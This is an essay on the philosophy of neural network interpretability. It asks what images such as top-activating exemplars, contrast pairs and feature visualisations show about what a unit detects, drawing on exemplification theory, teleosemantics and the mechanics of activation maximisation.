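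A classifier assigns each image to a class, so there is a definite set of images that it labels "robin", and an example can typify part of that set. A unit only outputs a number, so it has no such set until someone chooses a threshold, and nine of the images that activate it most strongly don't show where the threshold should be. The unit also had no labels of its own in training, and it may not detect any single property. Exemplification theory allows for that, because an example can purport to exemplify a feature that its referent lacks, as a picture of a robin with a blue breast would. Establishing what an image exemplifies, or purports to exemplify, is therefore part of establishing what a researcher is using it to say about the unit, and doesn't settle whether she is right.

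The paint company knows the colour before it prints the card, whereas researchers make images to find something out. Elgin's mining inspector is a better comparison, because he samples the air in a mineshaft to learn something nobody yet knows about the gases in it. But he does know in advance that the sample is to exemplify the proportions of the gases, and to how many significant figures. Elgin thinks agreement about what a sample exemplifies, and how precisely, is typical of science. In a drawing by Hokusai, by contrast, the thickness of a line, its texture and even the weave of the paper may all count, with no limit on precision. If scientists never agree about what an experiment exemplifies, Elgin takes that as strong evidence that the experiment is flawed.

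By this standard, people read synthetic images more like drawings than like air samples. They often see the image before deciding whether its curvature or its colour matters, and they have no agreed rule for how finely to read it.

### Nuts and rabbits

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) discussed the difficulty of learning from examples before there was a theory of exemplification. It begins with Augustine's account of learning words as a child from elders who named things and moved towards them. Later, someone defines "two" by pointing at two nuts, and the learner might suppose that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Wittgenstein says the problem is not limited to numbers, since a learner could equally take a person's name for the name of a colour or of a point of the compass. Saying "this number is called 'two'" prevents the mistake if the learner already understands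 the word "number". Whether the teacher needs to add the word depends on how the learner would otherwise take the definition.

W. V. O. Quine described a harder case in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is studying an unknown language, and a speaker says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's history, and anyone who points at the rabbit points at those too. Seeing more rabbits won't help the linguist choose between these translations. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but only after deciding which of the speaker's expressions means "the same". Quine argues that different decisions about that expression can compensate for different translations of "gavagai", so that all the translations fit what the speakers say.

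Other examples can separate Wittgenstein's rival interpretations. A speaker who means the number will also call two chairs "two", while a speaker who means that group of nuts will not. Nothing the linguist could point at would separate Quine's rival interpretations. The first kind of rival is the important one for explaining units. Every image that shows a baseball also shows undetached parts of a baseball, so researchers who disagreed about which of these a unit detects would expect the same activation for every image, and could safely ignore the disagreement. If they disagreed about whether the unit detects baseballs or grass, some images would prove one of them wrong.

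### Nine baseballs

Suppose the nine images that most strongly activate a unit all show white balls with red stitching on grass. The unit may be detecting baseballs, balls in general, white discs, red stitching, red next to white, grass, white on green, or the whole scene. It may also be detecting something viewers overlook, such as a sharp object against a blurred background. If all nine images share all these properties, they rule out none of these possibilities. They do count against the idea that the unit needs a property found in only some of the images, such as a ball lit from the left.

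The nine images establish little about what the unit detects. If we consider only three properties (a ball shape, red stitching and grass) and treat the unit as either on or off, the properties can occur in eight combinations. A complete rule for the unit states whether it is on or off for each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The nine exemplars all show the same combination and are consistent with 128 of these rules. Ninety more photographs like them would still leave 128. Each new combination that researchers test halves the number of remaining rules. The results below are invented.

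| Image | Ball | Red stitching | Grass | Unit | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine exemplars | yes | yes | yes | on | 128 |
| Empty lawn | no | no | yes | off | 64 |
| An exemplar with the stitching retouched out | yes | no | yes | off | 32 |
| An exemplar with concrete in place of grass | yes | yes | no | on | 16 |
| Flat piece of stitched leather on grass | no | yes | yes | on | 8 |
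| The same leather on concrete | no | yes | no | on | 4 |
| Plain ball on concrete | yes | no | no | off | 2 |
| Bare concrete | no | no | no | off | 1 |

The empty lawn, a non-activating contrast, rules out "grass" but not "baseball on grass", since grass could be necessary without being enough. The two edited photographs each form a minimal pair with an exemplar, meaning that the two images differ in one respect. The ball without stitching does not activate the unit, which rules out "ball" and "white on green". The ball on concrete activates it, so every description that requires grass is wrong. The leather rules out "baseball", because it activates the unit without being a ball.

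At that point eight rules still fit, but "red stitching" is the only simple one in terms of the three properties. Another, "red stitching, or a plain ball on concrete", sounds absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) reports Goodman's view that which symbols people successfully project depends largely on what is customary in their community, and custom certainly favours "stitching" here. A network has no such custom, and "cats, foxes and cars" would also have sounded absurd before Olah and colleagues found unit 55.

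These contrasts work the way Elgin says experiments do. To find out whether the chemical bisphenol-A causes cancer, scientists put genetically identical mice in otherwise identical environments and expose half of them to the chemical. The mice's genes and surroundings still affect their health, but both groups share them, so the experiment does not exemplify them. Similarly, the photographs with and without stitching both contain grass, so the difference in activation cannot be due to the grass.

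Real units activate by degrees, so weakly activating images add information that an on-off table leaves out. Suppose the unit's activation is about 10 for the exemplars, 5 for a striped candy cane, 3 for red zigzags on white paper and 1 for a baseball with blue stitching. These values suggest that the unit responds to thin red marks on white, and most strongly to stitching. They also show that the table depended on a threshold. If the threshold were 4, the candy cane would count as "on" and "stitching" would look like too narrow a description, but it would look right if the threshold were 6.

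Several rival descriptions of what the unit detects still fit the results. Suppose every image in the table had a blurred background. Adding blur as a fourth property gives sixteen combinations and 65,536 possible rules, of which 256 fit the eight results. Pictures of balls, leather and concrete also can't show whether the unit responds to clock faces. An edit rarely changes only one thing, either. Replacing grass with concrete also removes green and alters the contrast at the edge of the ball, so the two pictures are a minimal pair only if we describe the change as "grass or no grass".

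### Extreme examples and teaching examples

People choose examples for teaching differently from how activation ranking selects them. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to imagine they were astrobiologists training newcomers to identify alien species. Each species was a series of pictures of one creature gradually turning into another, and participants chose one, two or three pictures to teach with. When limited to one, they chose the midpoint most often (26.4% of trials), followed by the two ends (12.5% each). When allowed more, they spread their choices out. The distance between their most different choices exceeded chance by 22.5 percentage points of the range when they chose two pictures and by 33.8 when they chose three. The most popular set of three was both ends and the middle.

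Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with selection rules that used similarities computed by two neural networks. One rule scored each picture by its average similarity to the rest and took the highest scorers. With three choices and one of the networks, it picked pictures at about 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55 of the way along the range, which is quite unlike what people did. Rules that judged the set as a whole came closer. One of them picks the set *S* that maximises

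$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in S} \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

The rule scores a set of examples by adding up how similar each picture in the species is to the nearest example in the set. A near-duplicate of an example already in the set adds almost nothing to the score. This rule, alone or combined with one that rewards differences between the examples, matched people's choices best.

Choosing the top nine images for a unit resembles the unsuccessful rule, except that the score is activation instead of typicality. Each image is selected on its own score, so a ninth baseball on grass counts as much as the first. The images also come from one end of the unit's range, whereas people who could choose more than one picture tended to include both ends of the alien series. The comparison is limited because both ends of that series belonged to the species, so participants could not use a non-member as a contrast.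 Qiu and colleagues also did not show the chosen pictures to learners, so the study describes what people think will teach well but doesn't establish that it does.

An advantage of the top nine examples is that researchers can select them without any opinion about the unit, while a teacher has to know what she is teaching. Qiu and colleagues cite a model by Shafto and others in which teachers choose the examples that most increase a learner's belief in the correct hypothesis. A researcher who wrongly believed that a unit detected baseballs could use the same method to choose very convincing examples of baseballs.

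Mann considers the related objection that nobody can make an exemplar, in her sense, without already having the understanding it is supposed to provide. She replies that some examples pass on understanding and others are a source of it. She illustrates this with the work of Cammarata and colleagues, who studied each of the roughly 10,000 neurons in a network and made visualisations of them to learn what they respond to. An image can be a source of understanding only if it adequately represents what it refers to, and she thinks researchers can ensure this by using suitable procedures and drawing on what they already know.

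That seems right, but a researcher who doesn't yet know which features matter cannot draw arrows to them, so images made for discovery get less stage setting than images made for teaching. Contrasts are a partial exception, because she can replace the grass with concrete before she knows whether grass matters.

### Captions and contrasts

Suppose the researcher writes "red stitching" under the nine photographs. Readers now know what she means, but they would have known that from the words alone. This suggests that her claim is in the caption, and the photographs now only illustrate it.

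An image and its caption can together have a determinate content that neither has alone. Topological Media Lab's *Aphorism 31-38*, a commentary on Wittgenstein, reproduces his example of someone who points to a vase and tells a companion to look at its marvellous blue, not its shape. The words direct attention to the colour, but the companion has to look at the vase to see which blue it is. Similarly, a caption such as "this texture" selects a kind of property, and the image shows which one, perhaps more exactly than any description could.

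A caption's content is still only what the researcher says about the unit, and a false caption can be just as determinate as a true one. The contrast images and their activations add facts about the unit. Whether the unit is off for the ball without stitching doesn't depend on the caption. Viewers must still see how the two photographs differ and decide whether to call the difference "stitching", "red marks" or "red arcs on white". If they can't see any difference, as with an adversarial pair, they learn only that there must be one.

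Wittgenstein thought people could still learn from examples, because an explanation has to prevent only the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur. Teachers and learners have similar eyes and interests, so most possible misunderstandings never occur to them. Viewers cannot rely on such a similarity with a unit, and the description that fits the unit may be one that no viewer would think of. Contrasts that researchers devise will miss it for the same reason. Images drawn at random from every level of activation might capture it, because they can vary in properties that nobody has thought of.

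## Whether a unit detects one determinate thing

Anyone who looks for the description that fits a unit assumes that there is one. If nothing makes it true that unit 6 detects stripes rather than baseballs, then an image that seems to settle the matter either way is misleading. Philosophers of mind have long argued about what gives an internal state one content rather than another. They wrote mostly about animals, but several of their theories can be applied to units, and these theories can give different answers about what a unit detects even when all the facts about its activations are the same.

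### Two meanings of "feature"

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds that single papers use "feature" both for a part of a network (a vehicle) and for a property of its input (a content). In 2020 Olah and others wrote that features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but the same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are parts of dogs. Elhage and others (2022) mostly meant properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally meant directions in activation space.

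Researchers also have several candidates for the vehicle, the internal object that represents something. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four objects that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the elements of a learned dictionary of directions, and the nodes of a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

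*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" for any representation in a model "corresponding to a human-interpretable concept". Every feature therefore has content that people can understand, by definition. A unit that responded to a relation between pixels that nobody can recognise would not count as a feature.

### Flies, food or small dark moving things

Neurophysiologists have faced the problem of naming what a cell detects. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. Each frog faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere, and the experimenters used a magnet on the outside to move small objects across it. Earlier physiologists had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin's group wanted to include things that a frog would eat or flee from.

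They sorted the fibres into four main groups and called one group convexity detectors. These fibres did not respond to changes in the general lighting. If a fibre's receptive field, the region in which stimuli affect it, was about 7° wide, a dark square 8° on a side produced no response when it entered edge first but a good one when it entered corner first. A dark object about half as wide as the field produced the largest response. They also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

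Lettvin and colleagues considered the name "bug perceivers" for these fibres. Their general rule was to find the quality that excites a fibre most, name that quality, and take the fibre to measure how much of it a stimulus has. Researchers follow much the same rule when they name a unit after its top nine images. Lettvin's group had more evidence, because they had also varied the lighting and the background and found that neither mattered. Barlow, Hill and Levick largely agreed with the group's ideas but did "not feel happy with the names they give their units", as they wrote in a 1964 paper quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014).

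One reason to doubt the description "bug" is that a frog will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a piece of dangled meat, and will starve surrounded by food that keeps still. Philosophers have asked whether the state that makes a frog shoot out its tongue represents a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The three occur together in the frog's usual surroundings, as baseballs and stripes do in the exemplars for unit 6.

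### Causes and errors

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains Jerry Fodor's objection with the case of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief represents whatever causes beliefs of that type, its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", so she has made no mistake. Any other cause of the belief would also become part of its content, so error would be impossible. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

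A further difficulty is deciding which link in a chain of causes a state represents. A dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern produces a state in the brain, so the state could represent the light or the retinal pattern instead of the dog. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that both problems arise for neural networks. They criticise the hypothesis that large models converge on a shared representation of reality, which is supported by evidence that different models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. They argue that such correlations and similarities do not determine what any activation represents. They also cite a proof by Gröger and others that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger.

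On the simple theory, unit 6 detects every striped shoe that excites it, and CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output correctly detects the noise image that the network classified as a bell pepper. Because the theory allows no errors, it cannot explain why a network fails. Explaining failures is one of the main reasons for attributing contents to units.

### Five theories and one unit

One influential family of replies, teleosemantics, appeals to functions. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't do so. In the same way, a state can have the function of representing a fly and still misrepresent. Organs are usually said to get their functions from natural selection, but several teleosemanticists hold that learning can also give functions. That view could apply to a neural network, which is trained even though it has no ancestors.

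The following facts about unit 6 are invented to compare the theories. Curved stripes like a baseball's stitching excite it, whether or not they are on a ball, and a ball without them does not. All the training photographs that excited it contained such stripes, and 70% showed baseballs. The later layers use its activation only to raise the score for "baseball".

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his 1988 version, a state gets this function when learning makes it control behaviour because of what it indicates. Training a network is a little like this, since it strengthens the connections from a unit if doing so reduces the network's errors. To apply Dretske's theory to a unit, we would therefore look at what its activation correlated with in the training data.

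Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, poses a dilemma for Dretske about what "indicates" means. If it requires a perfect correlation, so that the property is present every time the state occurs, unit 6 indicates stripes and not baseballs. But learners rarely meet perfect correlations, and this reading rules out errors during learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, unit 6 indicates both stripes and baseballs, along with many other properties. Dretske himself worried about bacteria that swim towards magnetic north and so reach the oxygen-free mud they need. Their internal magnets could have the function of indicating either the mud or north. Similarly, a unit that can find baseballs only by their stripes could have the function of indicating either baseballs or stripes.

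For Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on the systems that act on it, which she calls its consumers. The state represents the condition that had to hold for them to succeed in the way that explains why they exist. Snapping at small dark things helped ancestral frogs only when the things were food, so the frog's state represents food. The consumers of unit 6 are the units in later layers, so the relevant facts are its outgoing weights and their effects on the class scores. With the facts as supposed, raising the "baseball" score reduced the network's errors only when the photograph showed a baseball. The unit therefore represents baseballs, and a striped shoe that excites it causes an error even though nothing has malfunctioned. If the later layers also used the unit to recognise zebras and deckchairs, baseballs would explain only some of their successes, and it would be natural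 to say that the unit represents stripes, even though its own responses were the same.

Critics object that Millikan's theory assigns contents that are too specific or too remote. A fly helps the frog only if it is free of infection and no crow is standing nearby, so perhaps the frog's state represents an uninfected fly without a crow. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system would have to be sensitive to signs of those further conditions, and it isn't. A classifier raises a similar difficulty because it is trained to agree with labels. Training would penalise it for correctly identifying a baseball that somebody had labelled "glove", so a strict application of the theory might assign the content "image that people label 'baseball'".

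Paul Pietroski illustrates remoteness with imaginary creatures that like the sight of red. They climb a hill every morning to see it, which keeps them away from predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their inner state represents the absence of predators, even though they would readily walk up to a red flag surrounded by predators. It may seem equally odd to say that a unit represents baseballs if it cannot tell a baseball from a striped shoe.

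On Karen Neander's theory, which focuses on what produces the state, a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system has the function of responding to. Selection can give the system the function of responding to a property only if that property affects it. Nutritional value does not affect a frog's visual system, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. For unit 6, we would examine the incoming weights, the responses to altered images and the training that favoured those responses, and conclude that the unit detects stripes. The unit could still make errors, because a response to noise would be an error if training never favoured responding to noise.

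Neander argues that the state represents the object rather than the light on the retina because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Critics doubt that this works, and the argument is even harder to apply to a classifier. A classifier receives only pixels, so "stripes" might mean stripes on objects or a striped arrangement of pixels.

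Neander and Millikan can draw different conclusions from the same image. Activation maximisation follows the derivatives of a unit's activation, so the resulting image is evidence about which properties the unit is sensitive to. Ranking the training photographs by activation gives evidence about what the activation correlates with. Neither method shows what later layers do with the activation. If a synthetic image contains stripes but no ball, Neander can treat it as evidence against the claim that the unit represents baseballs. Millikan can accept that stripes are enough to activate the unit and still hold that this is how the network represents baseballs.

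In Nicholas Shea's theory, a system with representations has the task of reliably producing some outcome from a range of inputs, and natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival has made that outcome stable. The system performs the task through internal parts that correlate with things in the environment or mirror relations between them. For unit 6, the task is to label photographs correctly, and we would ask which correlation explains the unit's contribution. We could remove the unit and see which labels go wrong. If only the labels for baseballs did, that would favour "baseball", though a full explanation would also mention the stripes.

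*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* cites Harding (2023), who drew on theories of content to recommend which probes and interventions researchers should use. She argues that one existing intervention method, Iterative Null Space Projection, fails to distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one.

Landau and Keren recommend Shea's approach for networks because it doesn't require evolution. They discuss it using Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by lightning in a swamp. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled representational content at first and would acquire it by learning from his successes and failures. Similarly, if a network's weights matched GoogLeNet's by coincidence, its unit 6 would produce the same synthetic images and the same ranking of photographs, but on a historical theory it would not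 yet detect anything.

On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a representation's content is whatever the learning system tends to make it track better over time in response to prediction errors. Researchers could therefore investigate what the unit represents by resuming training and observing what happens to the network's mistakes about striped shoes. If the unit gradually stopped responding to shoes, it would represent baseballs. If its responses stayed the same but later layers learned to discount them whenever a shoe was present, "stripes" would be the better description.

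The theory suits learning systems, but it fits unit 6 awkwardly. Buckner applies it to whole agents that can detect their own errors, whereas a classifier in training depends on labels that people supply, and it stops learning when researchers fix its weights. He also thinks that modest contents close to appearances look more promising for simple components such as edge-detecting cells, and that view would favour stripes as what unit 6 detects.

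### Indeterminacy as a fact

From the same invented facts, Neander's theory yields "stripes", Millikan's yields "baseball", and Dretske's result depends on how he defines indication. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that cases like the frog's have no single right answer. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. Neander calls contents early in this sequence "low" and those late in it "high". A low content makes the state true more often, but a high content makes its truth more useful to the animal. If unit 6 represents stripes, it was correct for all 100 photographs that excited it. If it represents baseballs, it was correct for only 70, but "baseball" is the information that the later layers needed.

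Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but "tall" still has a meaning, and nobody would apply it to a toddler among adults. Similarly, the frog's state can have indeterminate content and still not represent airgun pellets, even if pellets sometimes trigger it, because responding to pellets never helped a frog. Bergman supports his view by pointing out that experts disagree both about which theory is correct and about which answers a correct theory should give. He thinks the best explanation is that the contents really are indeterminate.

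This argument seems weaker to me than the comparison with vagueness. The experts may be using "content" for two different things, both determinate. Who is right also matters little for explaining a unit. Once a researcher has reported that unit 6 responds to stripes and that the network uses it to find baseballs, choosing a single word for what the unit detects adds nothing to the explanation.

The problem also varies between units. If the later layers used unit 6 for everything with curved stripes, Millikan and Neander could both say that it detects stripes. Bergman also argues that human beliefs can have determinate content because they take part in inferences. It is doubtful that anything similar determines what a neuron in a middle layer detects, since the neuron only passes on a number.

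### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan holds that explanations in cognitive neuroscience do not need content. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument with the example of a neural state involved in recognising faces. The state correlates with faces, with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a scientist who says that it represents faces has picked the description that best shows readers why the work matters. Egan calls this content a gloss. The explanation itself consists of the mathematical function that the system computes, the processes that compute it, and facts about how the system's states vary with the environment.

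If she is right, what a unit detects is partly relative to an interpreter, as the content of a picture is on the recognitional view. Two researchers could agree about every weight and activation of unit 6, yet one could label it "stripes" for engineers while the other labelled it "baseball" for the public.

Heemskerk accepts two conditions that Egan sets for content to be part of an explanation. Scientists must use the content to distinguish one internal state from another, so that a different content would mean a change in what the system does or how it does it. A natural relation must also fix the content, independently of what suits the scientist. He argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both conditions. Chang and Tsao distinguish neural states by their contents, which depend on what the system itself can encode and decode, so they have much less freedom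 to choose a description.

The first condition is easy to apply to unit 6. Replacing it with a unit that responded to plain balls and ignored striped shoes would change the class scores, so "baseball" and "stripes" can describe different systems. Egan could answer that the new unit would compute a different function, and that her explanation already includes the function a unit computes. That answer is strong for artificial networks, because researchers can write the function down exactly. But people can't tell from reading a list of weights how the unit will respond to the next photograph, and a description such as "curved stripes" can help them predict it. If those predictions are correct, the description is more than a way of presenting the research. Egan's view seems most plausible when both researchers expect the same activations and the same effects on the scores, because then they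 can choose between the words only according to their purposes.

### Whether single units stand for anything

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, sees no good general reason to believe that the units between a network's inputs and outputs correspond to anything in particular, though most of the debate takes this for granted. He thinks the inputs and outputs themselves do correspond to things in the world. He distinguishes two senses of representation. In the functional sense, a pattern of activation represents if it has an identifiable effect on behaviour or helps the system achieve a goal, and he grants that networks obviously contain such patterns. His doubt concerns the relational sense, in which a scientific model represents its target if parts of the model correspond to aspects of the target, as the parts of a scale model correspond to those of a bridge.

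One of Duede's cases is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat a compound takes in or gives off as it forms. Its creators inferred from the activations that early layers learn which elements are present and later layers learn how elements interact. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layers represent such things. He makes a related point about heat maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a classification. A map that highlights an eagle's beak suggests that the network has learned "beak", but inactive units may matter just as much.

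He also argues that if a network distributes its work so that every unit helps to compute every output, then adding one training example or retraining the network changes what each unit contributes. A unit's content would be so contingent that there is no reason to expect it to have a meaning of its own. I don't think contingency supports that conclusion. A frog's optic fibres could have evolved differently, but they still respond to small dark objects and not to a photograph of grass being waved.

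Duede's conclusion is about what we are entitled to believe in general, so evidence about particular units, such as curve detectors, could justify exceptions. We can also accept the conclusion and still call unit 6 a stripe detector in the functional sense, because that describes the unit's role in a classifier, which need not model baseballs in detail.

### Units that respond to several things

Polysemantic units, which respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, look like good evidence for Duede's view. Unit 55, which responds to cats, foxes and cars, is an example. Olah and others concluded that such a unit responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats and the shiny fronts of cars, "not some subtle shared feature".

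The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. For example, four neurons could represent six properties, because they can form six pairs. Suppose that cat faces activate neurons 1 and 2, car fronts 1 and 3, stripes 1 and 4, flowers 2 and 3, letters 2 and 4, and clouds 3 and 4, each with an activation of 1. A unit in the next layer can detect cat faces by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2 and responding only if the total is more than 1. A cat face gives a total of 2, a car front gives 1 and clouds give 0. Five similar units can detect the other properties.

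The scheme fails when properties occur together. A photograph of a cat's face against clouds activates all four neurons, every pair adds up to 2, and the next layer responds as if all six properties were present. Superposition therefore works only if most of the properties are absent from most images. In a real layer, the combinations are directions in activation space. With *n* neurons, only *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly at right angles and so interfere only a little.

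In this example the next layer uses the neurons in pairs, so on a theory like Millikan's the vehicles with straightforward contents are the pairs rather than the individual neurons. A researcher who studied neuron 1 alone would find that its top images were a mixture of cat faces, car fronts and stripes, and might conclude that it detects nothing in particular.

To find better units of analysis than neurons, researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activations down into a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once. These directions are often easier to interpret than neurons. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same activations can be broken down in more than one way, so it remains unclear which directions are the network's mechanisms. One direction may split into several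 more specific ones, depending on the experimenter's choices.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether a network must have one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the real one, and different decompositions of a network might similarly serve different purposes. Researchers who analyse directions instead of individual units still typically need feature visualisation to find out what those directions mean, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

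A polysemantic unit may still have a determinate content. "Cat faces, car fronts or stripes" is a clumsy description of neuron 1, but it fits, and it excludes flowers, letters and clouds. A graded content can also be determinate. If a unit's activation falls steadily as stripes become straighter, a graph of activation against curvature describes it better than any word, and the graph is determinate. A researcher who has missed the car fronts, or part of the graph, can correct the mistake by testing more images. This would not help if the content were indeterminate in Bergman's sense, because two descriptions would still fit even after researchers had measured everything.

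The disjunction problem returns when we ask whether each item on such a list belongs there. Suppose a unit responds to cats and to cars. If later layers use the response to cars to raise the scores for cars, cars are part of what the unit detects. If the response to cars is instead interference from another direction, and other neurons normally cancel its effects, it is better to call it an error in a cat detector. The unit's top nine images would look the same in either case.

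## How optimisation and priors shape a synthetic image

A synthetic image made for a unit may show something people recognise, such as a snout. Even if the unit detects something definite, the snout is evidence about the unit only if it results from the unit's weights. It may instead result from the starting point, the search procedure or the prior that researchers usually add.

### One step, repeated

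An invented unit is connected to only two pixels, whose brightnesses *p* and *q* lie between 0 and 1. Its activation is 2*p* − *q*, or zero if that is negative. The search begins with random values, say *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4. The forward pass runs the network on these values and gives an activation of 0.6. The backward pass works back through the arithmetic to find the derivatives, which are 2 for *p* and −1 for *q*, so brightening the first pixel raises the activation and brightening the second lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, *p* becomes 0.7, *q* becomes 0.3 and the activation rises to 1.1. The next step raises it to 1.6.

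In a network with many layers, the derivatives change as the image changes, so the program recomputes them at every step. Training uses the same backward pass but adjusts the weights instead of the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the researcher still has to choose a step size and decide when to stop.

A researcher also has to choose what to maximise. For an output unit such as "hartebeest", she could maximise the class score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. Lowering the other classes' scores also raises the probability, and Olah and colleagues found that maximising it gave worse-looking images. If she maximises the score instead, Nguyen and colleagues warn in their survey that the image for "hartebeest" will probably activate the "impala" unit too, because the two antelopes look alike. Horns in the image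 are then evidence of what activates the "hartebeest" unit, but not of what distinguishes it from units for similar animals.

### Why the pixels turn to noise

Nothing in this procedure makes neighbouring pixels change together. CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, which is 154,587 numbers. If a typical derivative were only 0.01, and every number moved by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation, the activation would rise by about 15 and hardly anyone would see a difference in the picture. Tiny changes scattered over the whole image can therefore raise the activation as much as drawing an object would. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents images that people could not recognise but that networks classified with 99.99% confidence, including a patch of static classified as a lion.

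Olah and colleagues write in *Feature Visualization* that they don't fully understand why the patterns are usually very fine, but they suspect the operations that networks use to reduce an image's resolution. For example, a unit might add up the brightness of a row of pixels through windows three pixels wide, each starting two pixels after the last. The windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each count twice and pixel 4 counts once. The derivative is therefore 2 at pixels 3 and 5 but 1 at pixel 4, and gradient ascent on a plain grey row produces alternating lighter and darker pixels. These stripes result from how the unit is built, but it would be a mistake to call it a stripe detector, because it only adds up brightness.

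The network's weights also affect how much of this noise appears. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that such patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The noise therefore carries some information about the network, even if nobody can interpret it.

### Penalties, blurring and jitter

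For the simplest units, one can calculate exactly what a prior does. A filter in the first layer multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $K_i$ and adds up the results. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared pixel values, the derivative for each pixel is $K_i - 2\lambda x_i$, which is zero when

$$x_i^* = \frac{K_i}{2\lambda}$$

The best image is the filter itself, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes. The penalty affects only the image's contrast, so everything recognisable in it comes from the unit.

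This depends on the penalty treating all patterns alike, and most penalties are designed not to. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large light and dark areas to fine ones that make up sharp detail. Total variation, a common penalty, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so falls mostly on the fine waves. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, which Olah and colleagues describe as a penalty that depends on each wave's frequency. If $p_f$ is the penalty for frequency *f*, the solution for the simple filter becomes

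$$x_f^* = \frac{K_f}{2\lambda p_f}$$

Suppose a unit responds equally to a broad wave and a fine one, but the penalty on the fine wave is nine times as large. The fine wave then appears in the image at a ninth of the strength of the broad one, and a viewer will underestimate how much the unit depends on detail. Penalties like this contain no information about particular objects, so they cannot add a snout or a baseball to the image. But they suppress real edges along with the noise. Bilateral filters, which smooth an image while preserving its edges, reduce this problem slightly.

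Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. The search then looks for an image that excites the unit on average over these transformations *τ*:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\,[\,a(\tau(x))\,]$$

If a filter is tuned to stripes one pixel wide, shifting a matching image by one pixel puts every light stripe where a dark one should be. The response falls from its maximum to its minimum, and the average over the two positions is zero. With stripes eight pixels wide, the same shift reduces the response by only a quarter. Random shifts, or jitter, therefore remove fine patterns without any explicit penalty on them. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, then scaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again. If a unit needed stripes at one exact angle, images made this way would tend not to show that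 requirement.

These hand-made priors improve local texture more than overall composition. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether CaffeNet learned the shape of a pepper or only its shiny green skin. The image can't show which, because adding another patch of skin may be easier for the search than completing a single pepper.

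### A different route to the same peak

Olah and colleagues also change how the search moves. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, they adjust the strengths of the waves that make up the image, scaled so that broad waves change faster than they would in pixel space. They also separate colours that tend to vary together in the training photographs. This is preconditioning, and it offers a reply to anyone who thinks that readable images must result from a biased objective. Preconditioning changes the path of the search, but according to Olah and colleagues it "does not change what the minimums are". (They are counting downwards, so the minimums are the best images.)

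The reply is correct about the objective, but researchers publish whatever image the search has reached when they stop it. Suppose the best image contains a broad wave and a fine wave, each of strength 1, and the search starts with both at zero. Each step closes 50% of the broad wave's remaining gap and 0.5% of the fine wave's. After ten steps the broad wave is at 0.999 and the fine wave is only at 0.05. After a thousand steps the fine wave reaches 0.99. Stopping at ten steps therefore gives a smooth picture, although the objective does not favour smoothness.

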